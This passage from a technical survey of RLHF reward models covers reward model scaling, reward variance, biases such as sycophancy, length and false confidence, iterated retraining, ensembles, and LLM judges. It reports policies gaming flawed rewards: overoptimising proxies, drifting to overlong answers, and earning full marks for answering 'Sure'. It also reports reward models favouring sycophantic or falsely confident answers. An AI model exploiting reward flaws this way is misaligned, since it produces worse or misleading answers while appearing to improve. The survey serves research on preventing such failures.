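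Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found a weaker effect. They trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter GLM4 policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. With PPO and four sampled answers per prompt, the smaller reward model raised the average to 52.3% and the larger one to 53.5%. With sixteen answers per prompt, the averages were 53.0% and 53.6%, so the benefit of the larger model was half as large. GRPO gave similar results.

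The larger reward model helped most consistently in mathematics, science and code. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness, the smaller one did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model fitted noise in the human preference labels.

They also found that larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter policy. This may be because the reward model could no longer judge the stronger policy's answers, or because the stronger policy had fewer easy mistakes left to correct.

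The team improved performance considerably more by using the same reward models for best-of-n sampling than by training policies with them. The reward models could evidently select better answers than the policies learned to write, so the reward model was not the only limit on these policies.

The increase in evaluator size does not explain the disagreement with Raychev and colleagues. Both experiments started with an evaluator as large as the policy and made it about three and a half times larger, from 4 to 14 billion parameters in one and from 9 to 32 billion in the other. But they measured success very differently. In the creative writing experiment, the gold judge wrote the labels that the proxies learned from and also rated the final stories. A larger proxy can imitate the gold judge more closely, including its quirks, and when the policy picks up those quirks, the gold judge rates its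 stories higher. In mathematics, a policy that picks up the reward model's preferences gets no credit unless its answer is right.

Win rates and benchmark scores are also measured on different scales, which exaggerates the contrast. A policy can win 79% of comparisons through a consistent difference in style, but its benchmark score rises only when it answers more questions correctly. The GLM4 policy already solved 85% of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K before reinforcement learning.

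A newer experiment in medicine and science also found small gains. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters using either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge or OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS-20B. In their main comparison of verdict formats, policies trained with the larger judge scored higher in 15 of 16 matched cases, but by only 1.5 points out of 100 on average. The two judges differ in more than size. GPT-OSS-120B, a relative of the larger judge, also did the final grading, which probably favoured the larger judge if it had any effect.

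### More comparisons or better ones

If a larger reward model fits noise more closely, improving the labels may help more than enlarging the model. Evidence suggests that the content of the training data matters at least as much as the quantity. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares reward models trained on four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The gain from doubling a dataset varied considerably and was highest for SafeRLHF, where accuracy rose by 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the model. The largest models, with 7 billion parameters, gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones.

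Reward models trained on more data were generally more accurate on new examples from the same dataset. Their scores on RewardBench, a broader test, did not always improve with more data and sometimes fell. A reward model can evidently learn more about one group of labellers and one kind of prompt from extra comparisons without becoming a better judge in general.

Hou and colleagues tested variety directly, with 11,000 mathematics questions and up to 40 solutions to each. For a training set of a given size, covering more questions always produced a better reward model than collecting more solutions per question. For example, five solutions to every question worked better than 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions, though both come to 55,000 examples. The reward model improved nearly linearly as the team added questions. This supports the suspicion that the data law found by Aouad and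 colleagues, whose datasets grew by adding prompts, partly reflects the value of new prompts.

Better supervision does not necessarily carry over to new tasks. Hou and colleagues also trained reward models on labels for each step of a mathematical solution, instead of one label for the final result. At both sizes, these models chose better answers to mathematics questions. On science and code questions, for which there were no step labels, the 9-billion-parameter model did better on code and worse on science, while the 32-billion-parameter model did the opposite.

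### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because it shifts probability towards answers that score above average. If the policy's usual answers all get nearly the same score, the policy barely changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Their central quantity is reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's answers to one prompt.

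Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, ordered from worst to best, and the policy gives each with probability 1/3. One reward model ranks them perfectly and scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, with a variance of about 0.00007. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It ranks B above C, so it orders only two of the three pairs correctly, but its variance is about 0.20.

Suppose that the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. The gradient of the average reward with respect to an answer's logit is

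π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) its reward and r̄ the average reward. For A, B and C, the perfect ranker gives gradients of about −0.003, 0 and 0.003. The flawed one gives −0.21, 0.12 and 0.09. Both discourage A, but the flawed reward model does so about sixty times as strongly.

If the true values of the answers are 0, 0.8 and 1, the gold reward at first rises 56 times as fast under the flawed reward model as under the perfect ranker. But without a KL penalty, the flawed model eventually leads the policy to B, worth 0.8, while the perfect ranker leads it to C, worth 1. The flawed reward model is therefore better only if training stops early.

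Razin and colleagues prove a general version for ordinary language models that produce text token by token. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average covers the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. This applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward. The variances in the example differ by a factor of about 3,000, whose cube root is about 14, so the minimum time is about 14 times longer for the perfect ranker. Since this is a lower bound, the true difference may be greater. The proof has to rule out a policy that starts slowly and then speeds up. It does so by showing that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

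A second theorem shows that a reward model's accuracy alone guarantees nothing about how fast it trains a policy. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simpler policy with a separate logit for every possible answer. The theorem does not show that accurate reward models are usually slow. It also does not apply to best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice because only the ranking of answers matters.

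Razin and colleagues tested this in practice using a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a compressed version of the gold reward that ranks every answer correctly but with smaller gaps between scores. All the reward models were on a common scale.

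| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
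| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the proxies also beat training on the original gold reward. Over longer runs, the gold reward of policies trained on a proxy levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, which is consistent with the overoptimisation experiments.

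After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on UltraFeedback had a correlation of −0.51, though this partly reflects the artificial compressed model, which is perfectly accurate and slow by design. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With so few reward models, these correlations are only rough estimates.

The table also shows that, of the five proxies, the one that scores best on UltraFeedback is the worst at judging the policy's own answers, so relying on that static test would have meant choosing the wrong one. The judges in the creative writing experiment had a similar limitation, since their training and their accuracy test both used stories written by people.

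High variance does not make up for low accuracy either. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the fastest rise in proxy reward, but it did not lead to a higher gold reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, because answers that one policy often gives may be rare for another.

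### Normalisation and tied scores

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by the same number does not necessarily fix low variance. Razin and colleagues had already put their reward models on a common scale, so different units do not explain their results. A common scale for the whole reward model does not help with a prompt where the model gives all the likely answers almost the same score.

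GRPO goes further by rescaling the scores for each prompt separately. The perfect ranker's scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the flawed model's 0, 1 and 0.9 become −1.41, 0.82 and 0.59. Training with the perfect ranker is no longer slow, and it now moves the policy towards the right answer. Raychev and colleagues saw the same cancellation when they trained their reasoning judges. They added a bonus for reaching the correct verdict in both orders, but within each group it doubled the reward for either every correct verdict or none, so the normalisation removed almost all of its effect.

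The variance argument does not carry over directly to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step the theorem does not cover. Razin and colleagues still report that the practical implications hold for GRPO. One plausible reason is that dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies reward differences that are only noise.

Exact ties are a harder problem, because multiplying equal scores leaves them equal. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Zhang and colleagues studied ties with judges that check an answer against a list of criteria and add up the weights of those it meets. In their example, six of the eight answers to a prompt score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. GRPO gives each of the six top answers the same advantage, about 0.47, even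 if one is much better than the rest.

Zhang and colleagues compared judges that mark each criterion true or false with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings, and the share of completely tied groups in seven. Policies trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence by itself because chance alone would produce a result at least this good 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, policies trained with ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, although ratings made the judge's verdicts less accurate in all four settings. The largest improvement was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a test of scholarly questions, and several others were within the range of variation between repeated runs.

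When a judge assessed all the criteria at once instead of one at a time, ties became more common and the policies did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. But most of the judges also became less accurate, so the ties may not be the cause. Ties cannot fully explain the differences between policies, because asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings without consistently reducing ties.

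### Errors that the best reward models keep

A reward model can be accurate on benchmarks and give answers clearly different scores while still favouring the wrong qualities. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such biases in five reward models. Four are near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model for classifying text. Three of the four come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose developers used the same training pipeline on different base models. Two of these are built on Qwen3, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of size.

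To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions for which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model preferred the answer that agreed with it in 43% of cases. The 8-billion-parameter model did so much less often, but still in 24% of cases.

Training also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI agreed with wrong suggestions in 58% of cases, more often than the tiny Skywork model. It also agreed with correct suggestions more often, in 99.6% of cases against 84%. The gap between these two rates measures how well a model tells correct suggestions from wrong ones. It was 41 points for both models, so the larger one agreed more often but was no better at telling them apart. DeBERTa agreed with wrong suggestions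 slightly more often than with correct ones.

Attempts to remove reward models' bias toward long answers sometimes created a bias toward short ones. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem and a correct one of either about 170 or about 480 words. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, and usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models, trained on data curated to discourage length, made more mistakes when the correct solution was long. A policy trained against such a model could learn to put brevity ahead of correctness.

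All five reward models also scored confident answers higher. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. When two answers were equally wrong, every model gave the higher score to the one stated without doubt. This bias is harmful in training because it rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is.

The reward models also had a subtler bias for or against the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the team measured how much more probable a text was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations with some individual models of magnitude 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The reward model's size made little difference to the average, which was 0.12 for the small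 Qwen-based Skywork model and 0.09 for the large one.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the reward model's internal activations over long correct answers, subtracted the average over short ones, and scaled the result to a unit vector p. Before computing the score, they replaced each activation vector h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the component along p. This reduced the length bias. Similar corrections worked for expressions of doubt and, in three of the five models, for an answer's position in a list. In best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

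The corrections barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was 70.1% before them and between 69.3% and 70.1% after. Fein and colleagues tested only for a loss of 5 points or more, which is a lenient standard when the top five models are about 5 points apart. The result also means that removing a bias does little to raise a model's score on the benchmark, so a developer who selects reward models by that score has little reason to remove biases.

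Deleting the direction associated with agreement did not cleanly remove sycophancy. The reward models became less likely to endorse users' mistakes, but they also became less likely to endorse users who were right, or got worse in other ways. The team did not train policies against these reward models, so how much of each bias a policy would pick up is still unmeasured.

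## What happens when the reward model stays fixed or is updated

A bias that looks small when developers test a reward model can grow during training, because the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays frozen. Developers can update the reward model, with or without new human labels. They can also combine several frozen reward models and hope that their mistakes differ.

### How a frozen reward model goes stale

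In the answer-length example, labellers compare answers of 50 to 200 words from the starting policy. Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length and equals 2x − x², where x is the length divided by 300 words. An answer of 150 words is then worth 0.75, one of 300 words 1, and one of 600 words 0. In the labellers' range the longer answer is always better, so a reward model that can only fit a straight line ranks every pair from the starting policy correctly. It learns to add about 0.39 points per 100 words.

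Training then makes the answers longer, which improves them up to 300 words. Beyond that, quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising at the same rate. By 600 words the answers are worse than the 150-word answers the policy began with, yet the reward model scores them 1.75 points higher. Repeating the original test would not reveal the problem, because the reward model's accuracy on that test set is still 100%, even though its accuracy is zero on pairs of answers longer than 300 words.

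Unfamiliar answers do more harm when the policy favours the ones the reward model overrates than when it produces them at random. Suppose two unusual formats are equally good, but the reward model overrates one by a point and underrates the other by a point. If the policy starts out using both equally often, the errors average zero. The ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective with β at 0.5 uses the overrated format about 55 times as often as the other, so nearly all the errors raise the score and the average error rises to 0.96.

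Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that more data of the same kind does not always solve this. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, training finds the reward model that best fits those answers. This generally differs from the one that best fits the current policy's answers, unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly. In the length example, the best straight line slopes upwards for answers of 50 to 200 words and downwards for answers of 300 to 600 words. A reward model that could fit a curve might have predicted the peak at 300 words from the short answers alone. A more flexible reward model can therefore stay accurate for longer if it extrapolates correctly.

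*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early case in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch on Atari games. The agent's score under the reward model rose while its score in the game collapsed. In language models, reward models have particular difficulty with high-quality answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the initial model's answers mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model has been trained on few of the better answers that it must later tell apart.

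### What the scaling law predicts for repeated rounds

The obvious remedy is to stop early, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to this case. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward. The k rounds together give

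R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The new reward models therefore add βd log k to what a single round would achieve.

With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, one round gives 10 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.30), or about 4.2. Four rounds of distance 2.5 give about 1.9 each, or 7.7 in total. With the same coefficients, the gold reward from a single frozen reward model peaks at about 5.0. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.7 points, but going from one round to two takes one more reward model, and going from four to eight takes four more. More rounds do not change α, so they do not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

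The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Each new reward model must then guide the improved policy as well as the first guided the original, although better answers are presumably harder to tell apart. The formula also assumes that distances add up across rounds, which Gao and colleagues infer from how KL distance grew in their runs. It leaves out the cost of collecting new comparisons for each round.

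The formula must fail for large k because log k has no upper limit. It predicts a gold reward of 15.8 with 100 rounds, and with enough rounds it predicts an arbitrarily high gold reward without moving the policy any further. This happens because the slope at d = 0 is infinite, so the formula overestimates the gain from very short rounds. If gold rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling derived by Aouad and colleagues is about 14.1 at this distance, and the formula exceeds it from 53 rounds onwards. Gao and colleagues expect the law to break down when rounds become too short, but they did not determine where.

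### New comparisons between rounds

The ways of updating a reward model differ mainly in whether people supply new labels.

| Method | What goes in | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | Human choices between the current policy's answers | The whole reward model, once per round | Labelling and delay |
| Pooled comparisons | The same, plus all earlier comparisons | The whole reward model, once per round | Labelling, and longer reward model training each round |
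| Reweighted comparisons | The original comparisons with new weights | The whole reward model, once per stage | Repeated reward model training |
| Continuous updates | The policy's new answers and internal activations, with the reward model's own scores | A small part of the reward model, at every step | Some extra computation |

Anthropic combined the first two methods in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and called the result "iterated online RLHF". The team deployed several snapshots of its policies at once for crowdworkers to compare, which made the answers more varied. The online policy did better than one from an ordinary run, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model trained to read twice as much text.

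It is hard to know how long to wait between rounds. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), rounds that are too short waste information in the labels, while rounds that are too long let the policy reach answers that the reward model cannot judge. New labels can also come too late, once the policy has stopped writing varied answers. For example, if every answer is about 600 words long, no comparison can show that 300 words would be better. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee point out in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that updating can also carry the policy's biases into the new reward model, because the policy writes the answers being compared.

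Groups with little money often cannot collect human labels during training. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a preference model from open datasets and used its choices in place of human ones. This gives the policy new comparisons of its own answers, but a preference model that is never updated can still become less accurate as those answers change.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a simulated labeller. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round they collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

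In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a KL distance of about 200. In the fourth round it stayed positive with every method of combining the data. A proxy trained only on the latest comparisons did much better than the first-round proxy with the same amount of data, so the improvement came from the newer answers. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200, but by the fourth round the pool was four times as large as one round's data. A sample of fixed size drawn from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, which suggests that the pool's size mattered more than its mixture of old and new answers.

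Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since averages can hide errors among the highest scores. In every round the two distributions diverged again at large KL distances, so each new reward model also became less accurate there.

These results do not test the formula of Gao and colleagues directly. The most robust method returned the policy to its starting point at the start of each round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. Continuing from the previous policy, which is the case the formula describes, worked worst. Policies trained this way had already overoptimised and lost variety, and their average gold reward never exceeded zero in the third and fourth rounds. When the team started each round from a mixture of the old and new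 weights, the policies improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover. A new reward model may therefore be unable to repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged.

Four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 processor for each seed and setting, with very small models and no human labellers. In practice, paying labellers would probably cost more than the computing.

### Updates without new labels

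Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the comparisons it already has. They give more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. For answers A and B, the weight is

w = π_now(A) π_now(B) / (π_start(A) π_start(B)).

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of six. In the length example, pairs of longer answers would gain weight. But if the data contain no answers over 200 words, the fitted line slopes upwards whatever the weights, because weighting cannot supply missing examples. The method also requires the starting policy's probability of writing each answer, so it cannot use comparisons of answers from unknown models.

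In theory, the weighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy as the number of comparisons grows. In practice, the weights of whole answers vary so much that a few pairs could dominate training. The language model experiments therefore used weights raised to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times as likely counted at most about 1.4% more than a pair whose probability had not changed.

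Yet the method beat ordinary PPO. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the gold model rated 73.6% of the method's summaries above the reference summary, compared with 62.9% for PPO, averaged over three seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, the win rate was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO.

Much of this gain came from also replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy at each stage, which let the policy move further from its starting point. In a test with one run per version, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the moving reference won 67.5% and the full method won 71.7%. The moving reference thus accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The rest may come from the weights, or from having a newly trained reward model with different accidental errors. The test did not include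 a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would have separated these two explanations.

Retraining the reward model more often gave worse results, although the formula for repeated rounds predicts better ones. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because PPO has to relearn it each time the reward model changes. The number of rounds has this practical limit as well as the mathematical one.

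Other methods update the reward model while the policy is training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes one that takes a reward model trained on older comparisons and adapts it to the latest policy's answers, and reports that this speeds up training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update theirs at every training step. Their reward model takes as input both the text and the policy's hidden states, the internal activations from which the policy computes its next token. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a new training pair. A second loss term pushes the scores of answers to the same prompt further apart. To keep the extra computation low, they train only the final scoring layer and the component that processes the hidden states.

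No person checks these pairs, so a reward model that overrates length could mark a long answer as preferred and learn the same mistake again. New information therefore has to come from the policy's hidden states. This means the policy influences its own reward, although it does not judge its own answers.

The team tested this with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length, Llama 3 8B won 28.4% of comparisons when trained with a frozen reward model and 34.5% when trained with the updated one. For Qwen2.5 3B, the figures were 21.9% and 24.8%. Training still made Qwen's answers longer with the updated reward model, but by 31% instead of 43%.

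The hidden states seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, Llama's win rate fell to 25.4%, below the result with the frozen reward model. A simpler version that updated only the scoring layer, without hidden states, helped in chat but reduced the win rate on a summarisation task from 75.3% to 66.9%, while the full method raised it to 81.6%. Training a reward model on its own verdicts without new information can evidently do harm.

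Part of the gain may come from larger updates rather than from reducing staleness. Wider gaps between scores make RLOO's updates larger, and Llama still won 31.5% of comparisons when the team kept only the loss term that spreads the scores. Larger updates cannot explain the whole gain, because GRPO divides out the scale of the scores and still gained 6.1 points from the full method.

The theory behind the method is also weaker than its results. Huang and colleagues prove that the frozen reward model's error is at most C + ΔL, and that the updated one's is at most √(1 − γ) · C + ΔL. C is the largest error that missing hidden-state information can cause, and γ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the hidden states match ideal ones. Δ measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the original ones, and L is a constant that limits how quickly the reward can change. The term for distribution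 shift, ΔL, is the same in both bounds, so the theorem gives no reason to think the method reduces the effect of distribution shift itself.

### Ensembles of frozen reward models

The main alternative to updating is to leave the reward models frozen and use several at once. Coste and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defence against overoptimisation. The policy's reward can be the average of the models' scores, the lowest score, or a score with a penalty where their scores differ.

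Suppose all four members of an ensemble score a 150-word answer at about 0.75. If they score a 600-word answer at 2.5, 2.1, 1.2 and −0.3, the lowest score is below 0.75, so training does not push the policy towards the longer answer. But if all four were trained on answers of 50 to 200 words, in which longer was always better, they are more likely to give scores such as 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. The lowest is then 2.3, and the policy drifts towards 600 words as before, because disagreement between members reveals only the errors they do not share.

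Averaging has the same limit. Suppose the gold reward has a variance of 4, and each member's score adds a shared error with a variance of 1 and an individual error with a variance of 3. If all of these are normally distributed and independent, the fraction of an apparent improvement that is real is

4 / (4 + 1 + 3/m),

where m is the number of members. One reward model gives 0.50 and four give 0.70, but no number of members can give more than 0.80, because averaging leaves the shared error untouched. Eisenstein and colleagues put the conclusion in the title of their 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

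Wolf and colleagues combined the two approaches by building ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. The members had learned from different answers, which should have made their errors less alike. But with 70-million-parameter members, using the average score did not work significantly better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter members, using either the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round the results were close to those from pooled data. One possible reason for the difference is that all the members started from the same pretrained model, and the smallest ones shared its inability to tell certain answers apart.

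An ensemble runs every member on every answer, so four members take about four times the computation of one. Wolf and colleagues also averaged the members' weights to make a single reward model, which avoids this extra computation and performed about as well as averaging the scores.

If the reward models in an ensemble disagree about a good but unfamiliar answer, using the lowest score discourages the policy from producing it. Retraining the reward model on similar answers could instead teach it to score them highly. Neither method removes a bias that the labellers share.

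## Whether a strong instruction-following model can act as the judge

Keeping a reward model up to date usually means paying people for new comparisons. A judge model could replace those people if its verdicts are reliable. The case for using one depends on judging an answer being easier than writing one, which is true of only some tasks.

### From an answer to a reward

A judge model either scores each answer separately (pointwise) or picks the better of two answers (pairwise).

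*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek's pointwise judge model. Given a prompt and any number of answers, the judge writes principles suited to that prompt, uses them to critique the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The team can run the judge several times, shuffling the answers before each run, and add up each answer's scores.

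Suppose a policy generates four condolence letters, A to D (the scores here are invented). On the first run, the judge generates three criteria for a good letter: warmth, a mention of the person who died, and no stock phrases. Its critique of A lists a shared memory as a strength and one cliché as a fault, and it scores the four letters 7, 7, 5 and 4. After four runs, the total scores are 30, 26, 22 and 18, which breaks the tie between A and B. GRPO converts these totals into an advantage of 1.34 for A and 0.45 for B. Training then makes every token of letter A more likely, including the cliché, because the critique affects training only through the total score.

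A judge that compares two answers doesn't have to score them, because DPO can use the preferred answer as the chosen one and the other as the rejected one. But judges often favour an answer because of its position. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept its judgments as training examples only if it chose the better answer both times. Comparing every pair this way takes many verdicts for larger groups. Eight answers make 28 pairs, which need 56 verdicts, while DeepSeek-GRM can score all eight in one run.

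Some judges work in stages, such as the one in *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It lists the differences between two answers, separates the important ones from those of style, turns the important ones into criteria, applies each criterion and then picks a winner. The aim is to stop the judge from choosing a winner first and then writing criteria to justify the choice. When the team produced training examples, it gave the model that wrote the criteria the list of differences but not the answers.

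A judge may change its verdict even when the instructions and order stay the same. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a test in which a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output.

### Agreement with people

Liu and colleagues trace the use of written principles to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, a model used such principles to compare answers, and its choices replaced human harmlessness labels. Lee and colleagues (2023) studied the same substitution under the name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF).

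The usual argument for replacing human judges with a model is that strong models mostly agree with people. The best-known evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) reports that the judge models used there agreed with expert annotators 85% of the time. That is higher than the 73% agreement among the InstructGPT labellers, but the two figures come from different questions and answers, and agreement is higher when the better answer is obvious.

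Average agreement also doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tested judges on questions where people hardly disagree. When unsure, the judges tended to accept an answer, especially the smaller ones. They caught completely wrong answers more often than partly wrong ones, and some accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as an answer. This might lower a judge's agreement by only a few points on ordinary answers, but it could ruin training, because a policy that happens to get full marks for "Sure" will soon give that answer almost every time.

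*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines still treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as asking the judge several times. It recommends separately tracking how often the judge rejects good answers and how often it accepts bad ones.

### Judge benchmarks and general ability

RewardBench and RM-Bench measure how often a judge picks the better answer in pairs where the right choice is already known. RM-Bench also tests whether style sways the judge. Chen and colleagues compared judges on both.

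| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B (scalar reward model) | 90.4% | 67.7% |
| RIGHTDIFF 4B | 84.8% | 74.1% |
| RIGHTDIFF 8B | 86.1% | 76.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their 8-billion-parameter judge surpasses the leading proprietary ones. It has the highest average score, but it trails GPT-4o slightly on RewardBench. The proprietary models date from 2024, so the comparison does not show how the frontier models of 2026 would do. It also omits the 32-billion-parameter judge that Yu and colleagues trained, which had reached 92.7% on RewardBench a year earlier. All these results are accuracies on static benchmarks. In the creative writing experiment, such accuracies poorly predicted how good a policy the judge would train.

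General ability clearly helps. In the results that Yu and colleagues collected, Llama 3.1 scored 65.7% on RewardBench with 8 billion parameters and 84.0% with 70 billion. But training specifically for judging can outweigh a large difference in size. Their own 7-billion-parameter judge scored 88.2%, more than GPT-4o. Most of the gain from this training came from difficult cases. An instruction-following Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 87.0%, and DPO on judgments of pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong or judged inconsistently raised this to 91.8%. Starting instead from the base model and training it to imitate GPT-4o's correct judgments before DPO gave 92.7%. The finished judge did about as well as the instruction-following model on general chat benchmarks, so the training did little harm to its other abilities.

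*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models as judges of answers to questions about Korean culture. When model size was controlled for, a model's score on RewardBench, which measures judging in English, predicted how well it judged in Korean. Its score on a test of Korean knowledge added almost nothing to that prediction. Judging therefore seems to be partly a skill of its own, but it does not replace knowledge, because the judges often failed to penalise false statements and errors about the culture.

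In the same experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was much better at comparing answers than at scoring them. It picked the better of two answers 82% of the time. When scoring single answers from 1 to 5, it came within half a point of the human score only 30% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would. The pairs were easy because the team chose answers with clearly different human scores. Even so, a model that scores single answers no better than chance may still supply reasonable labels for DPO.

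### The generation-verification gap

To measure whether a model judges better than it writes, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, compare its ordinary answers with the ones that survive its own judgment. Let u(x, y) be the true quality of answer y to prompt x. In mathematics, u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average quality of a model f is

J(f) = E[u(x, y)], with y drawn from f.

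A judge g estimates the quality of each answer, and a function w turns the estimate into a weight. The reweighted model is

f_w(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(û_g(x, y)),

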